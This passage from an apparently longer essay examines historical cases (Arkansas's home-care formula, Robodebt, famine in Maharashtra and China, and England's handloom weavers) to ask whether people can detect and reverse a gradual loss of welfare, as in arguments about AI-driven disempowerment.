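The company that supplied the software had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later estimated that this had left 19% of recipients worse off, though he considered the choice between the two versions marginal and wouldn't call it an error. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error its president admitted. This produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. According to AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), these faults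 emerged only during the litigation, after a careful review of the code and its documentation.

Recipients could also appeal individually without going to court, but of the 196 who did so during one period, only nine won, and most of those had Legal Aid lawyers arguing about procedure. An appeal is a poor way to find a software fault, because the person appealing has to say what went wrong. Even a successful appeal leaves the software unchanged for everybody else. When state officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to object, though the department itself hadn't known about the mistake. Another official replied that compensating those people felt like the right thing to do.

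### Two victories over paperwork

Jacobs won part of her case. In November 2016, Judge D. P. Marshall ordered the state to explain its decisions properly to her. But he rejected what he later called the core of the case, the claim that the system lacked standards a person could discover and check. He awarded only half the legal fees requested because she had won only in part (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2017). The award paid for 378.9 hours of work. Jacobs had died by then, and the judge directed the payment on behalf of her estate.

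The state improved its letters and kept using the formula. Dobbs got her hours back, lost them again, and then got them back while she was appealing.

Seven recipients then challenged the formula in state court on different grounds, arguing that the department had adopted it without giving the public proper notice of what it was changing. In February 2017 the court temporarily protected those seven from further cuts. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state Supreme Court upheld this order in November, and the recipients had alleged an average loss of 43% of their hours. On 14 May 2018 the lower court barred the department from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

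The department tried to keep the formula by passing an emergency rule, and the judge found the department in contempt of court, as Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state Supreme Court later overturned that finding. According to Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal official told the state that the Medicaid agency in Washington would not approve a return to the nurses' judgement because it was too subjective.

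The state therefore brought in another assessment system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a history of the case by the organisation that De Liban now leads, reports that the new system classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. More lawsuits followed, including one on behalf of Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia whose weekly hours of care fell from 33 to 24 (*2nd suit filed over in home care cuts*, Arkansas Online).

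Both courts acted because the department had explained itself badly, first to Jacobs and then to the public. Neither ruled that the formula treated people wrongly. Exposing the coding mistakes embarrassed the state and helped individual recipients, but it was not the basis for the rulings. If the department had published a clear notice in 2015, the formula might well have survived. The AI Now Institute expects such cases to become harder to win as automated systems become more familiar.

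The software was also only part of the cause. Fries told the Guardian that he had designed the formula to divide a fixed amount of care as fairly as possible, and had never claimed the amount was enough. The formula could set one group's share at twice another's, but the state chose the number of hours. Arkansas officials said that many people's hours had gone up, though recipients complained that the state produced no figures to show this. Someone who blamed "the computer" was partly right, but might have overlooked the people who set the budget.

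### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

In Australia, people on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because the government worked out each fortnight's payment separately. The tax office received annual totals from employers. Robodebt compared the two, and if someone didn't provide other evidence, the software divided the annual total evenly across the year and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings.

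Suppose a woman earns 1,600 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job. For the second half she claims Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing and gets the full rate, about $528 a fortnight in 2016. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned 13 × $1,600 = $20,800 that year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is $800 for each one, including the 13 when she had no job.

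In 2016 a person on Newstart could earn $104 a fortnight without losing benefit. They lost 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of $800 a fortnight would therefore have reduced her payment by $75 + $327.60 = $402.60. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate an overpayment of $5,233.80, although she owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits for part of a year often do so because their income isn't steady, so the method was most likely to be used on the people for whom it was least accurate. Officials had used averages before, but they had normally checked suspicious cases with the employer. Under Robodebt, the person accused had to do this work, which could mean finding five-year-old payslips from a company that no longer existed.

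The scheme began on a small scale in 2015 and expanded rapidly in 2016, until the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week. According to the Federal Court judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them through voluntary payments, deductions from later benefits and tax refunds it took.

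Many paid because they assumed the government must be right and they had made a mistake years before. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the conclusion of the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, which was that it had "made many people feel like criminals". Someone who feels like a criminal is unlikely to mention the letter to friends. An Australian with 600 acquaintances would have known roughly ten people with these debts, enough to make them suspicious if those people had talked about it.

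SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food to repay debts they didn't owe, and some died by suicide. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, who had each lost a son, gave evidence to the Royal Commission. In a petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, Madgwick writes that her son Jarrad received a debt notice on 30 May 2019 and died shortly afterwards. After she reported his death and disputed the debt, the government waived it. She says the government then used the waiver to argue that she couldn't join the class action.

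In 2019 the government disclosed that 2,030 people had died after receiving one of the scheme's letters between July 2016 and October 2018. Many of them would have died anyway, and nobody knows how many deaths the scheme contributed to. Some families, who had the letters and a record of phone calls, were much more certain about its role in a relative's death.

### The flaw was public in early 2017

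By December 2016 so many people were complaining that volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect their stories. Within weeks journalists and policy experts had explained the averaging mistake, which takes only division to understand. Lawyers in one government department had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. This should have ended the scheme, but tribunal decisions at that level were unpublished and bound nobody else. The department chose not to appeal to a level where decisions would have been published. Instead it accepted its losses in individual cases and kept sending letters. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported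 that the letters were confusing and the process often unfair, but didn't challenge its legality.

The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible at the time, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected the finding. Whatever his intention, anyone considering a public complaint could see that their own records might end up in a newspaper.

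Legal aid lawyers in Victoria brought a test case in early 2019 for a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, and the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. They brought another for Deanna Amato, who had learned of her supposed debt of about $2,750 when the government took her tax refund. A recalculation using her actual fortnightly pay showed that she owed $1.48. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone, and eight days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

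| | Arkansas formula | Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First harm | Early 2016 | 2015, on a large scale from late 2016 |
| Complaints in large numbers | During 2016 | December 2016 |
| Correct diagnosis | October 2016 for diabetes; later for cerebral palsy | December 2014 inside government; early 2017 in public |
| End | Court ban in May 2018 | November 2019 |
| From large-scale harm to the end | A little over two years | About three years |

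The two delays had different causes. In Arkansas, recipients spent months unable to find out why their hours had fallen, and needed a court to make the state explain. In Australia, anyone who followed the news could have known what was wrong by early 2017, though many people who had received a letter did not, and the difficulty after that was getting the government to stop.

The inquiry into who had known what about Robodebt began only after the government that had run the scheme lost an election, and the full account did not come until 2023. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality, as The Daily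 Aus reports in *Crude and cruel* (2023).

Compensation has taken longer still. The class action first settled for $112 million, on top of refunds, but that amount didn't reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. The payments are due before the end of 2026, and the government has moved to exempt them from tax (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The total cost to the government has exceeded $2.4 billion, according to SBS News.

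### Could people trace a larger decline in the same way?

On one reading, these cases support the detection objection. Poor and disabled people, with little money and no important labour to withhold, felt that something was wrong and got two governments to abandon their systems. Dobbs never accepted that 32 hours was enough, despite the official figures. The Australian government eventually paid back far more than it had collected.

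These cases also give some support to Rohin Shah's argument that machines are easier to inspect than people. Fries recalculated Jacobs's result in court and showed that it was wrong. Nobody could have rerun a nurse's judgement, and a prejudiced nurse might have shortchanged patients for decades without leaving any evidence.

But the Arkansas formula filled about 20 printed pages, and Robodebt's central calculation could be written in a few lines. Nobody could work through a modern AI model by hand in a courtroom. Lawyers could still test one by changing a single answer at a time and watching the result, perhaps with the help of other AI tools. They would first need access to the model, and the Arkansas case shows how much work it can take to get even a simple formula explained. In Idaho, state officials refused to disclose a similar formula, saying it was a trade secret. The families' lawyer,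 Eppink (2023), told a US Senate committee that the families had seen it only by going to court and were still litigating ten years after they first sued.

Both sets of victims could also sue, because a named agency had made a written decision about each person under a law that set out how it had to decide. If the Australian parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, Amato's debt would have been just as wrong, but the court would have had much less reason to strike it down. In the version of gradual disempowerment where AI companies outbid farmers for land and energy, no agency decides that a particular family should go hungry. The price of bread goes up, and the family has no written decision to challenge in court.

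The investigators also depended on people. For Robodebt, they had legal advice, emails and officials who could be made to answer questions in public. If software had designed the scheme, handled the complaints and drafted the replies, there would still have been records, perhaps better ones, but fewer people who had been uneasy at the time and could explain why.

Similar failures occurred even after earlier ones were exposed. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that an automated system in Australia had led to the unlawful cancellation of 964 jobseekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The law had changed to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody had updated the software to match. The jobseekers would have noticed at once that the money had stopped, but they could hardly have known that the law now required an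 official to consider their circumstances first.

Nebraska is defending a lawsuit much like the one in Arkansas. Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities, sued in 2026 over an assessment system that his lawyers say uses an algorithm to cut home care (National Health Law Program, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*). These are allegations, and the state may have a good answer to them. As in Arkansas, Bessey's lawyers are asking the state to set out its criteria and give people a real chance to spot mistakes (Legal Aid of Nebraska, *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state*, 2026). Kevin De Liban leads one of the organisations supporting Bessey.

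## Famine in China and famine averted in Maharashtra

The people who lost benefits in Arkansas and Australia could challenge an agency that had broken its own rules. When drought destroyed harvests in the western Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, farm labourers could also appeal to official rules, because instructions dating from the colonial era obliged the state to offer them paid work. They demanded it, and almost none of them starved. In China a decade earlier, tens of millions of villagers had died of hunger, some of them near full granaries. Hunger is the clearest hard-floor outcome, and people in both countries felt it and knew something was badly wrong, but only those in Maharashtra could make the government respond before mass starvation began.

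### Five million people on relief works

Landless labourers are usually the first to go hungry in an Indian drought. Nobody hires them to harvest a failed crop, and without wages they can't buy food even if the shops have plenty. British officials in India understood this by the 1860s. After 1880 they drew up Famine Codes, which told local officials to watch for early signs of famine, such as rising prices and families selling their possessions, and to offer work to anyone who asked for it.

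Maharashtra's drought tested this system severely. *Famine Prevention in India* (Drèze, 1988) reports that the state grew 124 kg of cereals per person in 1967–68 but only 49 kg in 1972–73, the third bad year in a row. In May 1973, nearly 5 million people, out of a rural population of about 35 million, went to the relief works each day. They built roads, dug irrigation works and broke so many stones that the state took years to use them all.

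A day's wage bought slightly less than a kilogram of grain, and Deepak (1974), in *1972-73*, complained that people on relief works across India were earning less than they needed to live on. But the state paid in cash, which mattered a great deal because its ration shops sold each person only 3 or 4 kg of grain a month instead of the intended 12. Workers could buy more from private traders, and rising prices drew in grain from other states, although the government had banned that trade. Drèze thinks smugglers may have brought in most of an otherwise unexplained 2.5 million tonnes. District officials let them, often because they feared food riots. One admitted to Drèze that he had hijacked a rail shipment of government grain bound for another state.

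In the ten worst-hit districts, people ate about 15–20% less cereal than usual. Farmers with land cut back nearly as much as labourers did, because they preferred eating less to selling their animals and fields. If the poorest third of the population had borne the whole shortage, a great many of them would probably have died.

Officials had strong reasons to work hard. Newspapers covered the drought constantly, and in 1973 members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about it. Labourers, many of them women, stopped officials' jeeps and surrounded government offices to demand work. Ambitious young administrators also saw the crisis as a chance to make their names.

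The national parliament applied pressure too. In the debate recorded in *Reported Exodus of famine-stricken people from Rural Areas of Maharashtra* (1972), the opposition member Madhu Dandavate told the agriculture minister that people were on the brink of disaster. Dandavate wanted the central government to restore relief workers' holiday allowance of 75 paise a week, which it had stopped. Another member cited a newspaper correspondent who had visited the area. The minister replied that nearly 2 million people already had relief work. Within six months, that number had more than doubled. He added that about 17,000 old and disabled people were getting free relief, a tiny number in a state where scarcity affected some 20 million.

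### Deaths after the rains returned

Drèze concluded that deaths in Maharashtra rose "little if at all". The demographer Tim Dyson disagreed in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, estimating about 130,000 excess deaths.

The disagreement is partly about which official figure to believe. Drèze preferred the one that put the 1973 rural death rate at 13.1 per thousand, lower than the year before. A later bulletin gave 15.6 for the same year, with a note to treat the figure with caution. In a population of 35 million, the difference amounts to nearly 90,000 deaths.

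Most of the excess deaths Dyson found came between July and November 1973, just after the monsoon ended the drought. Nineteenth-century famines in central India followed the same pattern. Death rates stayed low for months after a harvest failed, partly because malaria is rarer in dry weather. They peaked about a year later, when the rains brought malaria back to a weakened population. Because fevers were common at that time of year, a family that lost a child to one in September 1973 could easily have failed to connect the death with the drought, even though they remembered the hunger.

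Even if Dyson is right, 130,000 deaths in a state of more than 50 million people is a small toll for a harvest failure of this size. Dyson also accepts that Maharashtra directed its relief well. Death rates rose most in districts with relatively good harvests, perhaps because hungry people had moved there.

### How false harvest reports led to real starvation

Chinese villagers had far fewer ways to cope. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. The government moved peasants into communes that stored all the grain and fed everyone in communal kitchens. It banned private grain stores and food markets and stopped people from leaving, so a hungry family couldn't buy smuggled grain or look for work elsewhere.

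Local officials competed to report record harvests because the party rewarded enthusiasm and treated doubt as disloyalty. Their superiors added up the figures and passed them on. The government announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, almost twice the real amount, and then used that figure to decide how much grain to collect.

Suppose a commune harvests 1,000 tonnes but reports 2,000. If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, it demands 600 tonnes, which is 60% of the actual harvest. The commune's leaders can't explain the shortage without admitting they lied. When they deliver too little, their superiors conclude that peasants are hiding grain and send people to search their homes. The searchers may well find some, because hungry people do hide food, which appears to prove the reports true.

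The false figures also made the next harvest worse. Planners believed that China had plenty of food, so they moved workers from farming to steel-making and sowed less land with grain. The weather was also bad, and grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959. Yet the state's share of the harvest rose by more than a quarter that year, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

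Local officials could see people dying, but they had good reason to say nothing. In 1957 the party had punished about half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticisms it had invited them to make. An official who reported starvation risked the same accusation. If neighbouring counties kept reporting bumper crops, the official would also seem to be the only one who had failed. In *Tombstone*, a history of the famine, the journalist Yang Jisheng describes how officials in Xinyang, a prefecture where roughly a million people died, blocked the roads and held back 12,000 letters asking for help.

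### Peng Dehuai's letter

A few national leaders found out what was happening by visiting villages. According to *The Great Famine*, defence minister Peng Dehuai went to Hunan in early 1959 and concluded that officials had inflated the production figures. Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, went to Henan and concluded that false reports from the communes had fooled the provincial leaders. Their visits led to no serious change of policy.

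In July the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Peng wrote Mao a private letter about the failings of the Great Leap, and Mao circulated it to them. In *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) told his colleagues that he had taken sleeping pills three times and still couldn't sleep. He also advised comrades who wanted to hear only good things to listen to criticism. A participant whose recollections appear in Time's *No Dissent* had expected the meeting to moderate the party's radical policies. Instead, Mao removed Peng and his allies from their posts, and the policies became more extreme.

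Peng wrote again on 9 September, this time admitting his mistakes. In *Comment On P’eng Te-huai’s Letter Of 9 September*, Mao (1959) welcomed the letter and ordered the party to distribute it at every level, down to the local branches. Officials across the country could therefore read the defence minister's apology about two months before they had to collect the autumn grain. The party punished more than 3 million members in the campaign that followed. Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, later beat Peng, who died in custody in 1974.

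The government didn't respond systematically to the famine until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It sent workers back to their villages and let families cook for themselves again. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more grain than it exported. It then ran a propaganda campaign that blamed bad weather and corrupt officials, and allowed peasants to punish some of their local leaders. Many of those leaders had behaved terribly, but the campaign directed people's anger away from the men who had set the policy.

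Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. They differ so much because many deaths went unrecorded and because researchers have to guess how many people would have died anyway. For a long time, outsiders didn't know there had been a catastrophe. In 1969 the Harvard economist Dwight Perkins wrote that rationing and railways had averted a famine. Foreign scholars grasped the scale of the famine only after China published new population data in the early 1980s.

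### Enough food on average

Meng and colleagues found that rural China kept enough food, on average, to prevent the famine. After the state collected its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,329 calories a day remained for each person in the countryside. They estimate that people needed 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive.

The lower threshold seems too low for anyone to live on for long, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A bigger problem is that they count the whole harvest as food. If an eighth went to seed, animal feed and waste, the share Drèze deducts for India, the average would drop to a little under 2,000 calories. That would still have been enough if everyone had received an equal share, so some places must have had far less than others.

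Meng and colleagues studied 19 provinces containing 77% of the population. They didn't trust the harvest figures from the famine years, so they estimated production from things harder to falsify, such as weather, soil and the amount of land. Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, but only during the famine. They then looked at 511 counties in the 1990 census. A severe famine kills young children and prevents births, so it leaves fewer survivors born in those years. The counties with the best conditions for growing grain had unusually few of these survivors.

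Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set grain quotas. The state fixed each area's quota in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive areas, intending to leave all peasants enough food to work. It couldn't easily adjust the quotas when a harvest fell short, because communication was poor and honest reporting was politically dangerous. The invented figures below, in kilograms of grain per person, show how such quotas affect two villages of the same size when both harvests fall by 20%.

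| | Village A | Village B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Fixed quota | 180 | 30 |
| Food the planners expect to leave | 220 | 220 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Food actually left | 140 | 170 |

Village A grows much more grain than Village B but ends up with less to eat. If a person needs 150 kg to survive the year, people starve in A even though the two villages average 155 kg per person. The state could have prevented this and still collected just as much grain by taking 165 kg per person from A and 45 kg from B, but it would have needed to know the real harvests.

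By a rough calculation, this mechanism explains 32–43% of the famine deaths. Other causes, including the zeal of provincial leaders, could account for the rest. An earlier study attributed about 16% of the deaths to that zeal.

The finding complicates Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers' need for human labour has given people some protection. China's rulers needed peasants' work as much as any government has, and planned to feed them for that reason. The plan failed because the rulers relied on false numbers and punished people who corrected them. Their need for labour may have helped end the famine, since the 1960 harvest fell again partly because farm workers were too weak to work properly. But by then millions of people had died, and the regime survived.

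### Do democracies prevent famine?

Amartya Sen thinks politics largely explains why independent India has avoided famines like China's. *Africa and India* (Sen 1987) discusses the role of politics and the news media in famines, and Sen later argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Rulers don't starve in famines, so a dictator can ignore one, and without a free press he may never hear of it. An elected government with a free press learns about hunger from journalists and expects voters to punish it for doing nothing. Preventing a famine is also fairly cheap. Maharashtra's relief effort in 1972–73 cost about as much as a million tonnes of grain at local prices.

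The political scientist Olivier Rubin challenged this argument in 2009 with the cases of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, which all had elected governments. But the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda notes that the Malawian famine killed fewer than a thousand people, and that Niger's was tiny compared with the famine of 1931, when the country lost up to a third of its population. These cases show that democracies can have famines, but suggest that those famines are usually small.

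Bihar is a more serious problem for Sen. The state government waited until 20 April 1967 to declare a famine, only two months before the rains would make relief works very difficult. Drèze attributes the delay entirely to politics, including a general election that February. In the worst-hit areas that one survey covered, labourers were eating about 1,200 calories a day. The government admitted that 217 people had starved to death across the country, then said they had committed suicide by "voluntary starvation". Drèze suspects that many more people died than usual, but Dyson finds little evidence of this in Bihar's records, which are poor.

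Ireland is another difficult case for Sen's claim. About a million people died there in the famine of the late 1840s, although the country sent members to the parliament in London and newspapers reported the suffering in detail. Sen's defenders can fairly answer that few Irish people could vote, so this wasn't a democracy for the people who starved. But that answer narrows the claim, because it means publicity helps hungry people only if the government that could feed them has some reason to care about them.

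Famines had also become much rarer in India before it was a democracy. From about 1901 the Famine Codes worked reasonably well under colonial rule. But in 1943 the authorities in Bengal declined to apply their code, and about 2 million people died, by Dyson's estimate. This supports Drèze's view that India's later success came from a detailed plan as well as political pressure. The labourers who stopped jeeps in Maharashtra had an advantage over most hungry people because they could ask for something specific that officials already knew how to provide.

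### Hunger that causes no scandal

Drèze and Sen qualified their praise for India in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). In the mid-1980s India's death rate was about 12 per thousand, compared with 7 in China. Across India's population, that difference amounted to about 3.9 million extra deaths a year from undernutrition, disease and poor health care. At that rate, about eight ordinary years in India would bring more extra deaths than the Chinese famine, for which they used an estimate of nearly 30 million. With the highest estimate of 45 million, it would take less than twelve years.

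These deaths provoked far less response than the drought in Maharashtra. A child who is underweight for years and then dies of diarrhoea isn't news, especially where many families see such children as normal. Opposition politicians rarely bring down a government over a death rate that was just as high the year before. Sen's argument therefore applies best to sudden hunger. If hunger grew a little worse each year, a free press might give it as little attention as Indian newspapers gave to the children who died in ordinary years.

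### Too weak to protest, or hungry enough to riot

Hunger can also weaken the people who would need to protest. The volunteers in the Minnesota starvation experiment were conscientious objectors who wanted to help the hungry in wartime Europe, and many had started classes to prepare for relief work. On about 1,570 calories a day, they gradually lost interest in the classes and in running their own affairs. Ancel Keys, the physiologist in charge, concluded that there was no point in teaching democracy to starving people. The men became more argumentative once the researchers began feeding them more.

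The volunteers' apathy fits what happened in China, where many peasants stole unripe crops from the fields but no uprising threatened the government. But the volunteers were in a laboratory and had no one to overthrow, so their apathy doesn't prove that starving people never rebel.

Expensive food, however, often causes unrest. In a 2015 study, the economist Marc Bellemare compared monthly food prices from 1990 to 2011 with the number of news reports about food riots. Political trouble can itself make food more expensive, so Bellemare focused on price rises that followed natural disasters. Higher prices still led to more unrest. In April 2008 Haitians rioted over food prices, and within days the senate dismissed the prime minister.

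Both findings can be true, because rioters usually aren't starving. Most are townspeople who buy their food and can suddenly afford less of it. They live close together and close to the government, and they still have the strength to march. China's leaders cut urban rations but typically kept them above subsistence, so the people best placed to threaten the leaders were not the ones who starved. In Maharashtra, people protested when they were eating perhaps a fifth less than usual, long before they were too weak to protest.

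Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard found that in African and Asian cities between 1961 and 2010, high world food prices led to more protest in democracies than in autocracies. Where protest is dangerous, a government may hear little from its people even when they are hungry.

### How distant governments learn about hunger now

Governments and aid agencies now rely on analysts to tell them where people are going hungry. The United States created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts forecast hunger several months ahead using satellite images of rainfall and crops, local food prices and reports of conflict. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, began in Somalia in 2004. Governments, UN agencies and charities use it to jointly rate the severity of hunger in each area on a scale from 1 to 5.

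The fifth level is famine. An area generally reaches it when a fifth of households have almost no food, 30% of children are acutely malnourished and two people in every 10,000 are dying each day, which is 100 deaths a day in a district of 500,000. Analysts therefore can't confirm a famine until it is far too late to prevent it. Of the roughly 260,000 people who died in Somalia's food crisis between 2010 and 2012, about half died before famine was officially declared in July 2011. FEWS NET had been warning of the crisis for most of the previous year, but donors were slow to pay for relief.

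Governments can also interfere with the analysts. In December 2024 Sudan withdrew from the IPC system just before the IPC reported that famine was spreading there. The same week, FEWS NET took down a warning about northern Gaza after the American ambassador to Israel criticized its population figures and the US government, which funded FEWS NET, asked for a retraction.

In January 2025 the new American administration froze foreign aid and ordered FEWS NET to stop work, and FEWS NET's website went offline. The IPC and many aid agencies had used its data, so they had less information about where to send food during the wars in Sudan and elsewhere. FEWS NET resumed part of its work later that year.

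The United States then stopped publishing its main measure of hunger at home. Since 1995 the government had asked tens of thousands of households each year questions such as whether they had skipped meals because they couldn't afford food. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end the annual report based on these answers, saying that such studies "do nothing more than fear monger". According to the last report, 13.7% of households had struggled to get enough food at some point in 2024.

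Researchers can still follow the problem through other national surveys with similar questions, but they have lost a consistent thirty-year record just after Congress passed large cuts to food stamps, which help poor Americans buy groceries. A rise of one percentage point, or about 1.3 million households, will now be harder to detect.

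## English handloom weavers: hardship understood but not relieved

By the 1830s Parliament knew that many of England's handloom weavers were going hungry, because the weavers had been petitioning it for nearly thirty years. Older weavers remembered eating well, and many weavers blamed the power loom, which wove cloth by machine in factories. They also went on strike and smashed machines, but unlike the labourers who stopped officials' jeeps in Maharashtra, they got almost nothing.

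### From good pay to hunger

Making cotton cloth means spinning the fibre into yarn and then weaving the yarn. Machines took over spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795.

The flood of cheap yarn made plenty of work for weavers, who still worked at home on hand-operated looms. Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands took it up, including spinners who had lost their work to machines. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings (£2) in a four-day week.

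Pay then fell for more than thirty years, as figures collected by Acemoglu and Johnson show.

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handloom weavers in cotton | 184,000 | 240,000 | 213,000–240,000 |
| Power looms | Hardly any | 14,150 | At least 100,000 |
| A handloom weaver's average weekly pay | 20s | 8s 3d | 6s 3d |

In 1835, a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a handloom weaver's weekly pay could buy and averaged the four amounts. The average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820 and 81 pounds by 1834. The MP John Maxwell gave these figures to the House of Commons, according to Hansard, but mistakenly described all the food as flour. The older wage would have bought only about 100 pounds of flour, and cheap potatoes raised the average. Still, the weavers' pay bought about 71% less food by 1834 than it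 had around 1800.

Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six had about 47 shillings a week left in 1814 after paying for rent and loom repairs, and less than 8 shillings in 1833. In 1837 an MP told the Commons about a woman who gave her children bread while it was still hot, because less of it would satisfy their hunger for a while (Hansard).

### Power looms, too many weavers or the end of the wars

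Historians disagree about how much of this the power loom caused. Pay for weaving muslin in Bolton was already falling soon after 1800, when factories wove almost no cotton. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that the weavers' position had collapsed by then, so the power loom couldn't be the main cause.

William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an early twentieth-century history, attributes the early decline partly to the wars with France and America, which interrupted trade. Peace didn't help the weavers much, because German manufacturers bought English yarn and wove it themselves. The Colne family's earnings fell by almost half between 1814 and 1816, as the wars ended.

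There were also too many weavers. Their number more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. A weaver whose rate per piece falls by a fifth has to weave 25% more cloth to earn the same money, and if every weaver does this, the extra cloth pushes the price down again.

The case for blaming the power loom for the weavers' hardship is much stronger after 1820. Early models were hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. As power looms spread, the Colne family's weekly earnings fell from 23 shillings to 12.

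In 1833 an MP presented petitions from around Rochdale, where weavers were in distress although power looms made little of their kind of cloth (Hansard). The MP took this as proof that the machines weren't to blame. Power looms could still have lowered pay there, because weavers who lost other work to the machines could move into making the same cloth. I think the decline began mainly for other reasons, but the power loom did much to make it permanent.

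### Petitions, strikes and broken machines

The weavers' own explanation for their hardship changed over time. In February 1808 petitioners from Oldham blamed a slump in trade for wages that barely covered "the bare necessaries of life" (Hansard). That May, George Rose, a government minister, proposed a minimum rate for weaving cotton. He told the Commons that he did so because the weavers wanted it and their employers agreed, although he didn't believe in it himself.

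According to Hansard, one MP said high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a minimum wage would draw in more. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closure of foreign markets. Several speakers warned that employers would dismiss workers if they had to pay more, and Rose withdrew the proposal. When Lancashire weavers asked again in 1809, an MP wanted to dismiss their petition at once "out of lenity", to save them from false hope (Hansard).

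Two years later a committee considered further petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Scotland. In its report, which appears in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee deeply lamented the weavers' distress but rejected any interference with the freedom of trade. It opposed giving them public money even more firmly, because it thought this would raise endless expectations.

The weavers also asked for enforcement of the Statute of Artificers, a law passed under Elizabeth I that let magistrates set wages, but Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813. About 10,000 weavers went on strike that year, by Cunningham's account, but organising a strike was a crime and the authorities jailed strikers.

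Other people attacked the machines. In 1812 a crowd burned down a power-loom mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, and the authorities hanged four people for it. During the slump of 1826, Lancashire rioters destroyed about 1,000 power looms in a few days, and soldiers shot several people dead. Mill owners kept buying power looms despite the attacks.

Many weavers concluded that they needed votes. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing more than a dozen people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

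By 1823, weavers in Stockport were telling Parliament that machinery was taking their work and might leave many people with no means of support. They also blamed harsh employers and asked for a minimum wage. The MP who presented their petition said he didn't share these views.

The economist David Ricardo, then an MP, came closer to agreeing with them. In 1819 he had told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years. In the debate on the Stockport petition, he said machinery could harm the working classes generally (Hansard). Even so, he opposed any law against machinery, because other countries would keep using it and undersell Britain. He advised workers to be more prudent, by which he seems to have meant having fewer children.

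In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, described distress "bordering upon actual famine" in the cotton districts. It blamed the power loom and a slump in trade, and accepted that weavers could hardly find other work because most other trades were full. Charity had prevented famine and perhaps riots, but local relief funds were running out. The committee wanted to spend £75,000 to move about 1,200 families to North America. It also remarked that the weavers accepted the case for machinery more readily than anyone could have expected of people in their position.

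### The bill of 1835 and the Royal Commission

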